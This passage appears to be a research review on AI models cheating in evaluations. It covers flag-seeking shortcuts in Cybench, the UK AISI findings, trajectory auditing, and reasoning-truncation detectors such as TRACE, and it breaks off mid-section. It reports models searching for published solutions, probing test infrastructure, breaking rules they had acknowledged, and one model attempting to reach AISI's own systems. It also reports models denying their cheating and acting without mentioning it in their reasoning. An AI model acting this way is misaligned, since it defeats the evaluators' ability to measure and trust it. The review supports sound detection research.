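With tools, all eleven models scored lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the individual results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves. They may still be harder for agents, for example if the agents' search tools cover recent pages poorly. Switching to the new questions removes both remembered and leaked answers, so the comparison cannot show how much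 each contributed to the BrowseComp scores.

Fresh questions go stale because later models may learn the facts in training. Angulo and colleagues add that even a private test set is no longer safe once agents can reach it online. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are now on Hugging Face, so anyone who tests a search agent on them also needs to use a blocklist and review the agent's trajectories.

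## Instructions not to cheat in cybersecurity tests

Telling a model not to look up the answer takes almost no work, whereas blocklists and sealed environments take work to build and agents sometimes get around them. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested such instructions on 22 models in *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026). With the instructions, the models took shortcuts much less often and solved more of the problems without shortcuts.

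### Finding a hidden string

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a competitor receives a deliberately vulnerable program or some encrypted files and has to find a secret string, the flag. The format comes from competitions for human hackers. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the submitted string with the correct one, but a competitor earns full marks regardless of how they found the flag.

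Cybench is a benchmark of 40 challenges from past competitions. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, notes that competitors and organisers often publish solutions afterwards. An agent with web access may therefore find the method, or the flag itself. It may also find the flag on the machine it is running on. CAISI once discovered that agents had read a flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

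### Three prompts

Dreadnode used the 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, 13 of them in cryptography. Every model worked in the same harness, with a command line, Python and web search, for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Each model attempted each challenge once with each of three prompts:

- No instruction: the prompt does not mention cheating.
- Standard: the prompt tells the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and not to look for the flag in the test's own files or search the web for the flag or solution.
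- Severe: the prompt warns that the run is monitored, lists the prohibited actions, and threatens automatic failure even if the flag is correct.

This gave 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 runs, and the researchers audited every trajectory. They then excluded Grok 4.20's 23 runs with the standard prompt, most of which ended before the model had done anything.

The audit looked for two kinds of shortcut, searching the web for a published solution and probing the test's own infrastructure for the flag. Researching a general technique did not count as a shortcut. In the table, a success is a clean pass if the audit detected no shortcut and a flagged pass otherwise.

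| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| All passes | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Clean passes | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Flagged passes | 78 (15.4%) | 30 (6.2%) | 11 (2.2%) |
| Runs with a shortcut, passed or failed | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

Without an instruction, 37.1% of passes (78 of 210) involved a shortcut, and 21 of the 22 models used at least one. The severe prompt reduced shortcut use by about three-quarters, but eight models still had at least one flagged pass. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it, but read it about 80 messages later, after its own attempts had failed.

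The kind of shortcut changed too. Models searched the web for the solution in 25 runs, down from 161, but probed the infrastructure in 20, up from 15. Seven models probed the infrastructure only under the severe prompt, so the researchers suggest that the prompt redirected some of the cheating. But five extra runs out of 506 is a small increase, and without repeat runs nobody can tell how many of the seven would have probed it without the severe prompt.

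Kouremetis (2026), in the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, says that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the paper treats the increases as indistinguishable from chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, went from one flagged pass to two. Gemini 3 Flash had a larger increase, from shortcuts on 7 challenges without an instruction to 16 with the standard prompt. However, those runs were unusually long, and the increase is not significant after allowing for the number of models compared.

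### Did the models solve fewer challenges?

The standard prompt hardly changed the total number of passes. The 21 models with valid runs in both conditions had 205 passes without an instruction and 204 with the standard prompt. Flagged passes fell from 75 to 30, and clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that models that would otherwise have looked up the solution kept working, and that some of them succeeded.

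Under the severe prompt, total passes fell from 210 to 185. To judge whether chance could explain this, the researchers looked at pairs of runs in which a model took no shortcut with either of two prompts. In 18.9% of these pairs, the model passed once and failed once. If changes in either direction are equally likely, a model's total on 23 challenges can easily differ between runs by

2 × √(23 × 0.189) ≈ 4 challenges.

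The same calculation for all 506 runs gives about 20, so a fall of 25 is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The severe prompt may have prevented some successes that depended on a shortcut, or discouraged some permitted research.

*CTFusion* (2026) reports a larger relative loss on another set of challenges. Its instruction told agents to rely only on their own reasoning and not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With this instruction, the combined passes of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49 in 360 attempts (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%). By an unpaired test, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The lost passes may have been recalled or looked-up answers, but the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using helpful background knowledge.

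### Why subtracting flagged passes gives a lower bound

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend the clean pass rate as the measure of genuine capability. It treats every flagged pass as a failure, although the model might have solved the challenge without the shortcut. Let H be the number of clean passes and K the number of runs with a shortcut, whether they passed or failed. If D is the number of challenges the model would have solved with no shortcut available, then

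H ≤ D ≤ H + K.

Without an instruction, H was 26.1% of runs and K was 33.0%, so D could be from 26.1% to 59.1%. Even the lower limit assumes that the audit missed no shortcuts and that the models did not remember solutions from training. The challenges date from 2022 to 2024, so the models may well have remembered some solutions.

The range is very wide for some models. The figures below are numbers of challenges out of 23.

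| Model | Clean passes, no instruction (H) | Upper limit (H + K) | Clean passes, standard | Clean passes, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 16 |

Subtracting the passes with detected shortcuts leaves Opus 4.8 with 8 solved challenges, but with the standard prompt it solved 20 without a detected shortcut. The paper describes GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean, but the model had 9 clean passes with the standard prompt. The factor of five therefore mostly reflects how often GPT-5.4 took shortcuts rather than how much its score depended on them.

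Models take shortcuts at different stages. On one challenge, Opus 4.8 analysed the program for about 37 messages, recognised that the challenge came from a known competition, and downloaded the published solution. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried for more than 200 messages before it searched for a published solution. The researchers conclude that Sonnet 4.6 could not have solved its challenge alone, which is plausible. Opus 4.8 stopped its own analysis so early that its run shows little about what it could have done alone.

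When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

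### Closing the shortcut instead

Rerunning the test with the shortcut closed, as Cursor did in its sealed rerun of coding agents, would narrow the range, because the model has to keep working when it would otherwise have looked up the answer. But closing the shortcut can also remove legitimate help. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mentions agents that used the web for software packages, documentation and a database of factored numbers. CAISI therefore decided to allow package installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity tests.

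Dreadnode did not close the shortcuts, but the results with the severe prompt roughly indicate what would have happened if it had. Models had 210 passes without an instruction and 174 clean passes with the severe prompt, 36 fewer. This suggests that about 17% of passes depended on a shortcut, less than half of the 37.1% that involved one.

Most of the dependence came from a few challenges. On five of the 23, no model had a clean pass without an instruction.

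| Challenges | All passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five with no clean pass at first | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| The other 18 | 170 | 132 | 165 |

Models did almost as well without shortcuts on the other 18 challenges, but they lost about three-quarters of their passes on the five. Even on those five, subtraction underestimated what models could do, because they later solved three without shortcuts under one or both of the stricter prompts.

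The prompt may also have had effects unrelated to shortcuts. On the five challenges where at most two models had taken a shortcut when given no instruction, total passes rose from 64 to 73 with the severe prompt. This rise could be due to chance. But if the prompt made models more persistent, the extra passes would offset some of the losses, and the true dependence on shortcuts would be higher than 17%.

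### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also uses tests in which a model must find a flag, but each of its tasks has a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs of each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

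AISI reviews trajectories by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them.

Dreadnode also tested three of the models. AISI's rate for each lies between Dreadnode's rates with no instruction and with the severe prompt. GPT-5.4, for example, took shortcuts in 56.5% of Dreadnode's runs without an instruction and 8.7% with the severe prompt. This pattern would make sense if stated rules reduce cheating, although the two groups used different tasks. Neither study found that more capable models cheat more or less. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

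When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI says it did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably report their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model mentioned the action but called it allowed, which could be an honest misunderstanding of the rules. A denial is therefore poor evidence that the model did not cheat, and interpreting an admission depends on the model and the evaluator meaning the same thing by cheating.

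Reading the chain of thought was not enough either, because models often took a prohibited action without discussing it. Opus 4.7 determines when to write out its reasoning, and it rarely did so for these actions. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. An auditor can still find such shortcuts in the record of tool calls. Detecting a shortcut that involves no tool call requires another method, such as truncating the model's reasoning.

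### Auditing as a measurement

An auditor first needs a definition of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. AISI's definition covers actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. Dreadnode's runs without an instruction gave models a search tool and no rule against looking up solutions, so some models may have assumed that searching was allowed. The 33.0% is therefore a fair measure of shortcut use but a poor measure of disobedience, for which the 18.6% and 8.5% are better evidence.

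Dreadnode also counts a search for the solution as a shortcut even if it finds nothing, so a model that then solves the challenge by itself still gets a flagged pass. This is another reason the share of flagged passes overstates dependence on shortcuts.

The next problem is missed shortcuts. Dreadnode had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every trajectory, but found that this judge overlooked evidence in runs of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. Dreadnode therefore added a program that searched for telltale commands and search terms. When the program flagged something the judge had not, the judge looked again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. Runs that both found clean generally counted as clean without human review, so an unfamiliar shortcut late in a long run could go undetected.

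The paper does not report how often the judge and the program agreed, or how often the complete process was wrong. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested and had the second-lowest rate of shortcut use. The program and the human reviewer make favouritism less likely, but a second judge from another developer would have been a useful check.

False positives are a particular problem when detecting cheating in cybersecurity tests. Running a command that makes the target system reveal its flag is often the intended solution, while running the same command on the agent's own machine is a shortcut. Dreadnode's program could not always distinguish the two. CAISI's model judges also flagged legitimate solutions. They became much more reliable when they could read the official solutions, and clearer task rules also helped. CAISI used several judges and treated their disagreements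 as a sign that its definition of cheating needed refining.

Detection can depend heavily on which model acts as the judge. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe Meerkat, a system that groups similar trajectories and has an agent search them for violations. They compared three models as the agent on a coding benchmark where they had confirmed that one team's software supplied the answers to two tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found both cases and raised one false alarm. GPT-5.4 found one and raised three false alarms, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither and raised four.

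### Why earlier audits found so much less

Hamin and Edelman reported cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, and Stein and colleagues reported it in 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464), compared with Dreadnode's 37.1% of passes. CAISI, however, divided successful cheating by all runs, including failures. Calculated this way, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's.

Part of the gap with Meerkat comes from differing definitions. Stein and colleagues counted only runs that succeeded by cheating. They found another 11 in which the agent tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the challenge legitimately. Dreadnode would probably have counted these as flagged passes, which would raise Meerkat's figure to 27 of 464, or 5.8%. The researchers checked another nine cases by hand and found them legitimate.

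CAISI's logs also came mostly from older models. It found only four cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. CAISI's agents reached the web through the command line or Python, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. CAISI saw far more failed attempts than successful ones, but many of the failed attempts were guesses at the flag, which Dreadnode does not count as cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may have discouraged cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says its Cybench prompts did not forbid looking up flags or solutions. It might partly explain Meerkat's, since those runs came from a public collection. Running Dreadnode's audit on the same collection would show how much of the difference comes from the auditors and how much from the models, prompts and tools.

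## Answers hidden in the prompt and the measurement of effort

A model that copies an answer from its prompt makes no tool call for an auditor to find, and its chain of thought may look like an ordinary solution. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models with visible reasoning explained what they were doing in 72% of the episodes in which they exploited a test. An auditor who read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

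In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such cases by measuring effort. If copying an answer is easier than working it out, a model that copies should be able to answer before it has written much reasoning. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), cuts the reasoning short and checks how early the model can answer. (*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses the same name for a different project, a set of 517 coding trajectories.)

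### Training models to use a planted answer

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on problems with a planted shortcut. For the math problems, they put the correct answer in front of each problem as if it were the problem's number.

Problem "0", for example, is about a horse that moves like a chess knight and must return to its starting square. It pays one carrot for every move and earns two whenever it lands on a black square. The question is how many carrots it can gain. A knight changes colour with every move, so half of its moves end on black squares. The horse therefore earns as many carrots as it pays, and the answer is 0. One trained model calculated a gain of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse always pays more than it earns.

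For programming problems, the prompt contained a complete solution, along with an instruction not to use it and to admit any cheating. In other experiments, the shortcut was a flaw in the marking. The mathematics marker accepted any negative number, and the code marker accepted any program that contained the word "else". One model worked out an answer of 22 but submitted −22.

The researchers also trained a counterpart of each model on the same problems without the shortcut.

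### What a wrong hint measures

To find out which answers relied on a hint, Wang and colleagues ran the same problems with a wrong hint. If a model was right with the correct hint and wrong with the wrong hint, they labelled its response as dependent on the hint. Where the marker was flawed, they marked the responses again with a correct marker.

A wrong hint is a harsher test than no hint, because it can mislead a model that would have solved the problem alone. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B act as a tutor on 1,000 GSM8K word problems. It solved 782 with no answer key, 891 with a correct key, and 613 with a key that was too high by 1.

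The model solved 891 problems with the correct key. Without a key, it failed 145 of these (16%), and with a wrong key, it failed at least 278 (31%). By this measure, wrong-hint labels overestimate shortcut dependence by about a factor of two. They are better suited to finding responses that follow the hint, which is what TRACE is meant to detect.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique of forcing an early answer in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the science questions, then, most of the reasoning came after the model could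 already give its answer.

Lanham and colleagues used early answers to describe a model's behaviour across a whole task. TRACE gives a score to each response, and it asks whether the early answer earns the reward, not whether it matches the final answer. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete response.
2. The researchers cut its chain of thought at several points.
3. At each cut, they add markers that end the reasoning and start the answer, so the model has to answer immediately.
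4. They estimate the expected reward at that point. In mathematics, this is the share of five sampled answers that the marker accepts. In code, it is usually the share of tests that one program passes.
5. They plot the expected reward against the percentage of reasoning kept and calculate the area under the curve.

With cuts at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, joining the points with straight lines gives

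area = ¼ × (r₀/2 + r₂₅ + r₅₀ + r₇₅ + r₁₀₀/2),

where r is the expected reward at each cut. Suppose one response has expected rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Their scores are

¼ × (0.4 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.95

and

¼ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.325.

Both responses earn full reward, so final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish them. The first model could usually have earned the reward before it wrote anything, while the second needed most of its reasoning.

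Wang and colleagues decide which scores are suspicious by comparing them with the same model's average score before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.5, TRACE would flag the first response and pass the second.

### Comparison with a model that reads the reasoning

The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether the response really solves the problem. The monitor was Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code.

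They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as the ProcessBench score. Precision is the share of flagged responses that depend on the shortcut, and recall is the share of shortcut-dependent responses that the method flags. Suppose 100 responses depend on a hint, and a detector flags 80, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60, so its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. F1 also depends on how common the shortcut is. If 43% of responses depend on the hint, a detector that flags every response has an F1 of 0.6.

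In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with hints and tested it on problems with and without them. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics training problems had hints.

The score near 1.0 probably overstates how well TRACE detects reliance on a hint. The honest responses in this experiment included responses to problems without hints, and the hint stays in the prompt while the model gives its forced answers. TRACE may therefore have partly detected which prompts contained an answer. In another experiment, the researchers gave the same hinted prompts to the shortcut-trained models and their counterparts, and TRACE again did better than the monitor. But the dependent and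 honest responses in that experiment came from different models, which may have differed in other ways.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, by Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), makes a better comparison for mathematics and code. The study, which shares an author with TRACE, takes both kinds of response from one model, with a hint in every prompt. In the early steps of mathematics training, TRACE reached an F1 of at most 0.53 and the monitor at most 0.43. These steps are the more useful test because by step 20, 92% of responses depended on the hint, so flagging every response would have scored 0.96. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor about 0.1. TRACE did better than the monitor but was far from reliable.

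The same study introduces GRIFT, which calculates how training on a response would change the model's weights and sorts responses into two groups by the result. A strong model then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group took the shortcut. GRIFT's F1 score on code was about 0.8.

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used each method to choose honest responses for further training. In mathematics, a model trained on responses chosen with TRACE solved 35.0% of problems without relying on hints, compared with 32.0% for random choice and 37.1% for GRIFT. In code, TRACE did no better than random choice (15.4% versus 15.9%), while GRIFT reached 23.3%.

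### Why length and appearance reveal little

Chain-of-thought length did not reveal the shortcut. It changed similarly during training whether or not a model had learned to use the hint, because a model that copied the answer still wrote a full solution around it. Wang, Pham and colleagues also found no clear difference in the number of characters, words or sentences.

The monitor relied mainly on mistakes in the reasoning, which explains its better results in mathematics. In code, models wrote plausible explanations of the solutions they had copied. Both monitors are Qwen2.5 models, so a current model might do better.

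Reading a model's reasoning is a better way to catch a shortcut when the shortcut takes some work. Wang and colleagues replaced some hints with short calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn this shortcut, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor caught it more easily because the models had to write out the calculation. An effort test is therefore most useful for shortcuts that need almost no work.

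The researchers also suggest that TRACE can find unknown shortcuts. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a model to compare them, and the model identified the planted problem numbers. But they had already told it in the prompt that shortcut cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", so the result is weak evidence that the method can find a shortcut nobody suspects.

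### Early answers without a shortcut

A model can also answer early because the problem is easy or because it remembers the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied less on their written reasoning when addition problems were easier and when the models were larger.

Newer and larger models show the same pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They planted no shortcuts. They made the models answer early and also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal state.

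On 215 of 522 general-knowledge questions (41%), the probe was at least 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the first step to the last. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's early predictions were close to chance and improved as the model reasoned. TRACE could easily misclassify the early answers to the general-knowledge questions as signs of a shortcut.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured nearly the same area as TRACE in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, again with no planted shortcut. They tested three reasoning models on primary-school problems and on problems from the AIME competition. The results in English were:

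| Model size | Primary-school problems | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Difficulty alone can therefore move the score from 0.18 to 0.75. Language also affects the score, since the largest model scored only 0.38 on the same primary-school problems in Swahili. A fair threshold must be set on problems of similar difficulty in the same language.

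Liu and colleagues also checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the text before the cut. A model may write the answer early and then spend the rest of its reasoning checking it. If it is forced to answer during that check, it only repeats what it has already derived. When they gave less weight to such cases, the largest model's score in English fell from 0.75 to 0.53. TRACE does not make this adjustment, so it may flag a model that solves a problem quickly and then checks its work at length.

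Later reasoning can change an answer that a model reached early. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then changed it at step 38 when it identified the version. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting hints against a particular item into models' reasoning reduced the share of responses containing that item, normally over 99%, by 73 to 92 percentage points.

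### Where the threshold comes from

TRACE's threshold assumes that the model was honest before reinforcement learning. If it already used hints, its average score would be too high and TRACE would miss later cases. The method also assumes that honest training does not make a model answer earlier. This held in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the scores of models trained without a shortcut stayed level or fell. It may not hold if training makes a model much better at the problems, since more capable models can answer more of them early.

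Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using a small set of problems known to contain no shortcut. This would also help evaluators who test a released model without access to an earlier version.

### Hiding the answer key during the test

Shen, Shang and colleagues tested whether an early answer comes from the written reasoning or from the prompt. They took the explanations that the tutor had written with a correct answer key, cut them at five points from 10% to 100%, and forced an answer at each point. They tested the same partial explanations with the key still in the prompt and with it removed. Because the first cut is at 10%, the largest possible area is 0.9.

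| Explanation | Prompt during the test | Right with no explanation | Right after 10% | Right after 100% | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a key | No key | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% | 0.375 |
| Written with a key | Key visible | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0.900 |
| Written with a key | Key removed | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% | 0.375 |

With the key visible, the model could answer almost every problem before reading any of the explanation. Once the researchers removed the key, explanations written with the key in view revealed the answer no earlier than ordinary ones, so the early answers came from the prompt.

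A high score can indicate that a shortcut is available even when the model does not need it. The tutor solved 746 problems both with and without the key, and on 93.4% of these its area was larger with the key visible. An evaluator who treated every early answer as a sign that the model depended on the key would be wrong about most of them.

The problem is less serious when the hint is disguised, as in Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Their ordinary models saw the same problem numbers but could not answer early, presumably because they had not learned what the numbers meant. An early answer in these experiments is therefore evidence that training taught the model to read the number as the answer. By contrast, the tutor was told that its prompt contained the correct answer, so any capable model could have copied it when forced to answer.

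### A version that needs no reward signal

TRACE needs a grader to decide whether an early answer earns the reward. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compare each early answer with the model's own final answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sample five answers at each cut. The latency is the share of the reasoning written by the first cut where at least four of the five answers match the final one.

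Qwen2.5-3B answered 50 GSM8K problems twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median latency was 72.7% without the hint and 3.2% with it. In 43 of the 50 pairs, the model settled on its answer later without the hint.

The reported AUROC is also high, at 0.878. This is the chance that a randomly chosen response without a hint has a longer latency than one with a hint, so guessing would give 0.5. On the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without a hint, the AUROC rose to 0.931, so wrong answers alone do not explain the difference in latency.

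The researchers first expected the model to move away from its eventual answer and back more often when it reasoned honestly. A measure of these reversals scored 0.520, close to guessing.

The experiment has the same weakness as the tests with a visible answer key. The hint stays in the prompt during the forced answers, and every response in one group had a hint and none in the other did. The result therefore shows that latency can detect an available answer, but not whether it can separate a model that uses a hint from one that ignores it. The model solved 40 of the 50 problems without help, so it probably did not need most of the hints.

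The test doesn't need a marker, which is useful when nobody knows the correct answer, but this can cause other false alarms. A model that immediately guesses wrong and then defends its guess would also have a short latency. The test takes a lot of computation too, since a 300-token chain of thought requires about 50 forced answers.

### Limits of forced answers

Models do not normally stop mid-reasoning to answer, so a forced answer may not reflect what they have worked out. In Boppana and colleagues' tests of smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe became better at predicting the final answer as the reasoning continued, but forced answers improved much less. TRACE could therefore miss an early decision in a small model. Forced answers can also be unstable: on 80 of 1,000 problems, the tutor gave the right answer after 10% of its explanation but a wrong one after 100%, even though the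 answer key was visible.

Evaluators also need the full reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from part of it. Outside evaluators often lack this access to commercial models, as AISI did for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The method also fails if the model writes no reasoning. Wang and colleagues had to leave out one small model that learned to skip its chain of thought when it exploited the flawed code marker.

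Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to keep using the shortcut but reveal the answer only at the end, though they did not test this.

The largest model in the TRACE experiments has 14 billion parameters. The studies of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B confirm that early answers are common in much larger models, but they did not include planted shortcuts, so they cannot show whether TRACE would find them. Larger models answer more easy problems early, which would make shortcuts harder to detect.

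### Other measures of effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of tokens a model writes, though for agents researchers can also use the time spent on a task. Lanham and colleagues showed in 2023 that extra tokens are not useful in themselves. When they replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve, although the model had as many tokens to process.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on eight model variants and four benchmarks. Longer responses were usually less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594 between length and accuracy. This is probably in large part because hard problems produce both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. The result is therefore compatible with the gain from higher effort in the simulated shop, where the task stayed the same.

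Chen and colleagues propose measuring effort inside the network. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and the last layer produces the prediction of the next token. The researchers also turn the state of each earlier layer into a prediction and measure how far it is from the final one. Their measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

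where p and q are the two sets of predicted probabilities and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. D is zero when the predictions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If this happens only in roughly the last 15% of layers, it is a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while a number after an equals sign often settles late. The share of deep-thinking tokens correlated with accuracy at 0.687 on average, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence. The correlation was negative in two of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024. Each correlation is imprecise because the researchers sorted responses into five groups and compared the group averages. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about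 0.88 to reach p < 0.05.

The measures differ in what they require and in whether researchers have tested them on planted answers:

| Measure | What an evaluator needs | Tested on planted answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | The length of the reasoning | Yes, but it did not reveal them |
| TRACE | The reasoning text, forced answers and a marker | Yes, on models of up to 14 billion parameters |
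| Self-commitment latency | The reasoning text and forced answers | Yes, on 50 problems with one model |
| Probe for the final answer | The model's internal states and training examples | No |
| Share of deep-thinking tokens | The model's internal states | No |

Wang and colleagues suggest deep-thinking tokens as another possible way to detect shortcuts. A correlation between these tokens and accuracy is poor evidence that this would work, because a copied answer is correct but takes little effort. Researchers would need to compare correct copied answers with correct derived answers to the same problems and check whether the copied ones have fewer deep-thinking tokens.

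## A shortcut the model leaves unused

A shortcut can change how a model works even when the model does not use it. Goodhart Labs reported such a case in November 2026, while building HoneyBench, a benchmark that measures how often models cheat when a test gives them the chance. When a calculator was available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rarely used it but gave up on its task much sooner than it did without one.

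### Hard sums with a calculator within reach

Goodhart Labs asked the model to do hard sums without aids. The model submitted its answer through a tool, and in one version of the test this tool also worked as a calculator. The other version had no such shortcut.

| | Calculator available | No calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 17 | 19 |
| Stopped within three minutes | 12 (71%) | 6 (32%) |
| Average time worked | 3.9 minutes | 12.3 minutes |

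With the calculator available, the model worked for about a third as long. Hard calculations take a lot of writing without one. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method, for example, takes 400 single-digit multiplications before any addition. A model that stops early loses a correct answer only if it would have finished the calculation with more time, so accuracy need not fall in proportion to effort.

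### How strong is the evidence?

Of the 36 runs, 18 stopped within three minutes. If the calculator made no difference, these 18 would be spread at random over the two versions of the test. There are 8,597,496,600 ways to choose which 17 of the 36 runs had the calculator, and 187,899,012 of them include 12 or more of the early stops. Doubling this to cover both directions gives

p = 2 × 187,899,012 / 8,597,496,600 ≈ 0.044.

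This is Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups of runs, whereas McNemar's test is for paired runs. The result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one fewer run with the calculator had stopped early, p would be 0.09. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The measured difference is 39 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 62.

Results on other tasks were mixed, which weakens the evidence further. A researcher who makes the same comparison on five tasks with no real difference has about a one in five chance of finding at least one p-value this low. The average times may also mislead, because a few long runs can change them a lot. If one of the 19 runs without the calculator lasted an hour, that run would contribute more than three minutes to the 12.3-minute average.

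*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which gave Anthropic's coding agent the same tasks with different descriptions of what its code was for. In the first experiment, on speeding up code for graphics chips, the quality of the agent's work fell by 25% when the prompt said that the code would train a new model and that no human would review it. In a larger rerun, the gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive. The increase in run costs was more consistent.

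The Goodhart Labs result is therefore not enough to establish the effect, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more runs and a cut-off fixed in advance. If the true rates of early stopping were 60% and 40%, researchers would need about 95 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Giving up or holding back

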